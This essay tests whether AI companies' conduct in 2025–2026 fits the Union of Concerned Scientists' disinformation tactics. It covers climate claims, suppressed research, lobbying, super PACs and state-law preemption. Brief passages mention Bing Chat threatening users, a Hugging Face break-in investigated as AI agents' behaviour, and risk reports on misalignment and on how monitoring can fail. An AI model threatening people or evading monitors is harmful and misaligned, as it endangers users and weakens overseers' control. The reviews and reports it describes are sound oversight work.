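Technology companies often say that AI will help cut emissions. Ketan Joshi, an energy analyst, examined 154 statements about AI's climate benefits for a group of environmental organisations. He found that 74% of the claims were unproven, according to Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026). The Green Web Foundation's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* adds that 26% cited published academic papers and 36% cited no evidence.

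The 74% appears to be every statement outside the 26%. If so, "unproven" means a statement cited no academic paper, not that Joshi tested it and found it false. About 38% of the statements must have cited some other kind of evidence. Resilience's *Big Tech Accused of AI 'Greenwashing'* (2026) notes that the sample also includes claims by the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body. The 74% therefore does not describe technology companies alone.

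According to Friends of the Earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax*, Joshi found no example of a consumer generative system, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, producing substantial and verifiable emissions cuts. Many claims blur the difference between these systems and older types of AI that use much less energy, such as programs that forecast wind. Savings from wind forecasts are not evidence that chatbots reduce emissions, though a company could fairly reply that wind forecasting is AI too.

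Joshi's report describes such claims as a new form of greenwashing, according to *Tech companies overstate AI's climate benefits, report says* (Wittenberg, 2026). That term fits better than "the Fake", because a claim with no citation is badly supported but has no counterfeit study behind it. A Fake would require something like a commissioned forecast with a method designed to give the desired answer, or an internal estimate that a company had buried. Joshi's sponsors also have a position to defend, so UCS's advice to treat industry funding as a reason to check the work, not as proof of bias, applies to them too.

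Reports that OpenAI held back economic research are closer to UCS's definition, which includes hiding unfavourable results. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the company had become more reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms, and that economist Tom Cunningham had left after warning colleagues that the research team risked becoming an advocacy arm. OpenAI denied suppressing research. In eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, a spokesperson says the company has expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji.

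A company can do more research and still hold back some of the results, so the denial does not settle the question. But the accusation is incomplete, because no specific withheld study is publicly known. In the talc case, investigators could name the unreported tests. Comparable evidence here would be a finished OpenAI paper on job losses and a record showing that managers blocked it because of its findings.

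In internal documents from 2020, Google told scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research and required them to consult policy and public relations teams on certain topics, according to a Reuters report cited in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. In its 2021 article, UCS counts interfering with a study before publication as faking science. An instruction about tone is a mild version of this, but it becomes serious if it changes a paper's conclusions.

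The technology case most like Johnson & Johnson's involves virtual reality, not AI. Four Meta employees gave Congress internal documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the employees accused Meta of deleting and editing evidence, and its lawyers of advising researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta said any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

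### Unfavourable findings that AI companies publish

AI companies also publish facts that make their products look bad. OpenAI itself revealed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, and METR released a detailed report on it in late August, according to ABC News.

Johnson & Johnson did the opposite with its asbestos tests. Facebook's record also differs, since Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no research published by Facebook on failed measures against hate speech. However, one disclosure cannot show that a company publishes all its bad news, and Hugging Face, as the victim, might have disclosed the break-in anyway. A lab may also find it easier to publish a fault in a model, which other researchers can help fix, than a forecast that its products will put people out of work.

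Outside reviewers who see private material can partly check for selective reporting. In October 2026, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, meaning AI models acting against their developers' intentions. A second review, of the part on risks from automated research and development, followed on 5 November.

If a company leaves unflattering examples out of the public version of a risk report, people who read only that version could get too favourable a view. That would be a real problem, but it would not be good evidence of a Fake on its own, because the company may have a security reason. Details of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. The case for a Fake would be much stronger if the company had also hidden the examples from its outside reviewers.

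METR's access depends on the companies it reviews. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that METR could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. For the Hugging Face investigation, three outside researchers worked at OpenAI's offices over six days. Their statement on redactions, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Such statements are useful, but they cannot cover evidence that a company never showed the reviewers.

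## Tactics aimed at public debate and government: the Diversion and the Fix

A company can influence what the public and officials make of research findings without interfering with the researchers. UCS identifies two plays that do this. The Diversion is manufacturing doubt about largely settled science, and the Fix is manipulating officials and procedures. An AI company's conduct again counts as one of these plays only if it meets UCS's definition.

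### When a call for evidence is a Diversion

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, makes the best argument that AI has its own Diversion. In past debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries promoted biased science and complained that there was not enough evidence to act. The paper calls this the "Deny and Delay Playbook" and warns that calls for "evidence-based AI policy" can cause the same delay.

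To show the likeness, they print three quotations with the subject blanked out and invite readers to guess which is about AI. The first speaker wants no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The second allows that the risks might justify precaution but says "current evidence suggests otherwise". The third calls the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The first was a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, and the third was Fred Singer, arguing against climate action in 1990. The second quotation is the one about AI, and it comes from a 2024 letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, rather than a company, opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

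The quiz also leaves out how much scientists knew at the time. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was asking for evidence that already existed. In 1990 the UN's climate panel still expected unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect to take a decade or more. Singer therefore had better grounds than the doctor for claiming uncertainty, although waiting turned out to be harmful. SB 1047 dealt with mass-casualty harms that had not happened, which puts the AI letter closer to the climate debate of 1990 than to the smoking debate of 1965. The letter doesn't meet UCS's definition of a Diversion, because nobody had to manufacture the uncertainty.

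Some arguments for waiting are sincere. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, argue that we have no past data from which to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI. A strict rule based on a bad guess could do harm. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers, asked for a high standard of evidence only where policy was "highly committal", and called for testing and incident reporting.

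Casper and colleagues accept that people who make this argument are a diverse group. But they found that five of the article's 17 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. A note added in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not say what those affiliations were. Omitting these ties breaks the disclosure rule UCS would want, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

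Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for instance by making them register models, assess risks or report incidents. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible" beside the risks, though they don't estimate the cost.

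A company that asks for more evidence and then fights the rules that would supply it looks much less sincere than one that accepts them. So does a company that already has the evidence but doesn't publish it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and according to Casper and colleagues, the company never published a report on what went wrong.

### Companies that announce the danger

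Tobacco companies denied that their product was harmful, whereas the heads of several AI companies have said that theirs could kill everyone. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making, argues that these warnings help the AI industry as doubt helped the tobacco industry. In 2023 politicians were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Talk of extinction made those problems look small and suggested that only the companies could control the technology.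 In September 2023 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning, then praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. According to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act a few months later.

That sequence fits the theory but doesn't establish it, since European governments had other reasons to want a lighter law. Kayser-Bril also emphasizes that none of the executives who signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a moratorium on new models observed one. But Altman, Amodei and Hassabis never signed that letter. And Kayser-Bril thinks executives are more likely to have noticed the story's power than to have planned it together.

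The usual reply is that scientists with no product to protect say the same things. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, said that year that it was "quite conceivable" that humanity is a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. He has also spoken about present-day harms, warning in January 2026 that rich people would use AI to replace workers.

Both quotations appear in *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report by Public Citizen, a consumer group hostile to the AI companies. Tanglis and O'Grady also cite the executives' extinction statement and conclude that regulating such a technology should be a "no-brainer". Even if the warnings were designed to prevent regulation, they have given the industry's opponents one of their best arguments for it.

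Hinton's independence makes the warning more credible, but a company can still use a true warning to change the subject. Evidence of that would be a company invoking extinction to defeat a rule on, say, biased hiring software. In the SB 1047 debate, critics of the bill instead played down such risks. Lofgren complained in her letter of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks", and Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published an essay that year called *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. The industry is therefore divided on whether to take the danger seriously.

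Some technology companies still use the older method. Kayser-Bril reports that experts for Meta and YouTube, which were accused of designing addictive products, argued in court in March 2026 that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies. This argument is closer to a Diversion than anything the AI developers have said about extinction, although scientists do disagree about social media and addiction.

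### Data centres, foreign accounts and paid influencers

In June 2026 several pro-AI groups claimed that China was stirring up American opposition to data centres. According to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*, they had catalogued waves of social media posts from abroad and believed that most came from bots. One Facebook page, "Indiana Life", was run from Bangladesh, had 44,000 followers and repeatedly warned of harm to the state. The Coalition for Affordability & Prosperity, which opposes data-centre regulation, asked the chairs of the congressional intelligence committees to investigate.

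The groups admitted they could not say how many of the posts came from China or its proxies. An account in Bangladesh or Poland may belong to a foreign propagandist, or just to someone chasing clicks. Some posts were also based on real news. One from Africa described a Georgia neighbourhood's loss of water pressure, which The New York Times had covered.

Critics called the claim an attempt to dodge real complaints. Elena Schlossberg, an activist in Northern Virginia, said that people all over the country were asking for help. Gallup found in May that 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities, and in November voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Foreign posts may have added a little to this opposition, but they are a poor explanation for most of it.

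The claim resembles a Diversion because it shifts attention from electricity bills and water to the motives of the people complaining. But it casts doubt on who the opponents are, while UCS's definition is about doubt over science. NetChoice, one of the groups making the claim, also isn't a front group, because it is openly a trade association for technology companies.

Paid messaging is harder for the public to recognise. Model Republic's November 2026 investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles that mostly favoured the industry. The articles defended chip sales to China or attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts carried no sign of sponsorship. One that did was an advertisement naming Build American AI, which does not reveal its donors and has links to OpenAI's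 president, Greg Brockman, and to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

Other campaigns were connected to Innovation Council Action. Its founder, Taylor Budowich, had told Axios that the "factually dubious" narrative from foreign accounts deserved Congress's immediate attention.

Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. It found only that payment was likely, because it did not have receipts for every post. Groups that want more regulation also pay creators. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funds them through an openly advertised programme, the Digital Media Accelerator. Payment alone is not a Diversion. Of the cases here, the undisclosed posts come closest to one, because they hide an industry's involvement as a front group does. To meet the full definition, they would also have to dispute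 a well-supported finding, but a defence of chip exports is mostly an argument about trade and security.

### How many lobbyists, and for whom

Lobbying on AI has grown quickly, but Tran and colleagues' study of public comments did not cover it. Tanglis and O'Grady searched disclosures filed with the House of Representatives and found 3,570 people who had lobbied on AI at least once in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022.

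This count includes any lobbyist who mentioned AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres in even one filing, though that lobbyist may have spent most of the year on taxes. But the search missed lobbying on data centres that clients described only as "energy infrastructure". Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, and this total rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 2025 pairings. The US Chamber of Commerce employed the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55), but many clients were banks, hospitals and retailers.

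Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that this surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their data don't show that, because disclosures list the subject of the lobbying but rarely the client's position. A head count also can't show whether a client engaged in the conduct UCS objects to, such as undermining the use of science or exploiting connections to senior officials.

The report also describes two career moves that come closer to the revolving door, UCS's standard example of the Fix. Both involve former members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which has great influence over how data centres get their power. The consulting firm of its former chairman Rich Glick now represents the Data Center Coalition before PJM Interconnection, which runs the electricity market in all or part of 13 states. Another former commissioner, Allison Clements, is a partner at a firm that promotes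 data centres. In the e-cigarette case, UCS could point to meetings between a lobbyist and his old office, followed by a decision in the industry's favour. Tanglis and O'Grady describe no such decision here, so these moves are a reason to look more closely but do not yet amount to a Fix.

### Two California bills

The tech industry campaigned against AB 1018, a California bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan on software that helps to make decisions about people's jobs, finances and housing. The bill would have required developers to check their tools for bias and allowed consumers to correct and appeal automated decisions. The Assembly passed it by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025. In September the Senate narrowed it by exempting generative AI and shortening the time companies had to keep documents, according to the California Legislature's official analysis, *Automated decision systems*.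 Bauer-Kahan then held the bill back just before the legislature adjourned. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributes this partly to the industry's concerns.

Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, one of the bill's sponsors, told CalMatters (2025) that tech companies might use their "unlimited amount of money" against it the following year. But the opponents also included the state's largest health care provider and the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), an August letter from a business coalition, called the bill a "cost driver" and objected that it covered businesses of every size and even low-risk software. A company can make these arguments about cost and scope without denying that hiring software discriminates, so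 on this evidence the campaign was ordinary lobbying.

The opponents' campaign would look worse if they had also argued that there was too little evidence of discrimination, because the bill's bias checks would have produced some. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on technology and geopolitics, said that there "hasn't been massive evidence" of it, but not as part of this campaign.

Bauer-Kahan's bill returned in August 2026. In a post, the Orange County Business Council (OCBC, 2026) called the latest amendments "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill.

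SB 53, by contrast, divided the AI companies. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues had recommended all three measures as ways to produce evidence. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI did not endorse it and had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had made similar commitments to the federal government or under the EU's code of practice. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill.

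Anthropic's support may have been self-interested, since it already published a safety framework and the law would require its rivals to do the same. But the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law is not an obvious way to keep small competitors out. AI companies disagreed over this bill, and any account of what "the AI industry" wants from regulation has to explain why.

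### Election money

The industry's super PACs are split in the same way. Leading the Future favors light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First favors stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money does not go to elections.

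Published totals for 2026 differ because they measure different things. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that conceal their donors. Sataua puts spending on House and Senate seats by AI super PACs in both camps at $79 million. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) counts only direct spending by pro-AI groups, which reached $29 million by late October. A widely quoted figure of $250 million includes $170 million spent by cryptocurrency groups, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

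The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran in a June primary for a Democratic House seat in New York City. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed an opponent without gaining an obvious ally.

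After that the networks grew cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026) notes in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that Public First had some success in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against the incumbent Gabe Evans. Most Republicans backed by either camp in close races lost, but Republicans did badly overall, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of AI money. Altman had said in October that such money was clearly not working.

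Spending millions to defeat a legislator who co-wrote a safety law does not meet UCS's definition of the Fix. The target was a politician who backed a policy, the spending was legal and mostly public, and neither network was asking an agency to ignore a finding. The spending may still frighten other legislators, and anyone studying regulatory capture would count it as an example.

### Where preemption stands

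Leading the Future's main aim, a federal rule that overrides state AI laws, had not become law by 29 November 2026. Its supporters argue that companies cannot sensibly comply with many different state rules, and this complaint may well be fair. Most federal attempts to override state laws so far have come from the executive branch, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has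 no such authority.

Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 act. In May 2026, before the courts had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that, in the privacy group's view, dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Challenging a law in court is legitimate, and a company and the government can sue over the same law without one directing the other. This would be an example of the Fix if xAI had used its political connections to bring about the government's lawsuit, but there is no public evidence that it did.

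The leading proposal in Congress has become milder. A bipartisan draft in June would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, and would have overridden a California law on disclosing training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

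Casper and colleagues want governments to adopt these same kinds of rules to gather evidence. The bill would set its own national requirements, so it isn't simply a way to keep regulators ignorant. Striking down state laws in court, by contrast, would put nothing in their place. In November Trahan proposed going further and letting stronger state laws stand, which is known as floor preemption. The House, which Democrats will control from January, would then have to settle who decides whether a state's law is stronger.
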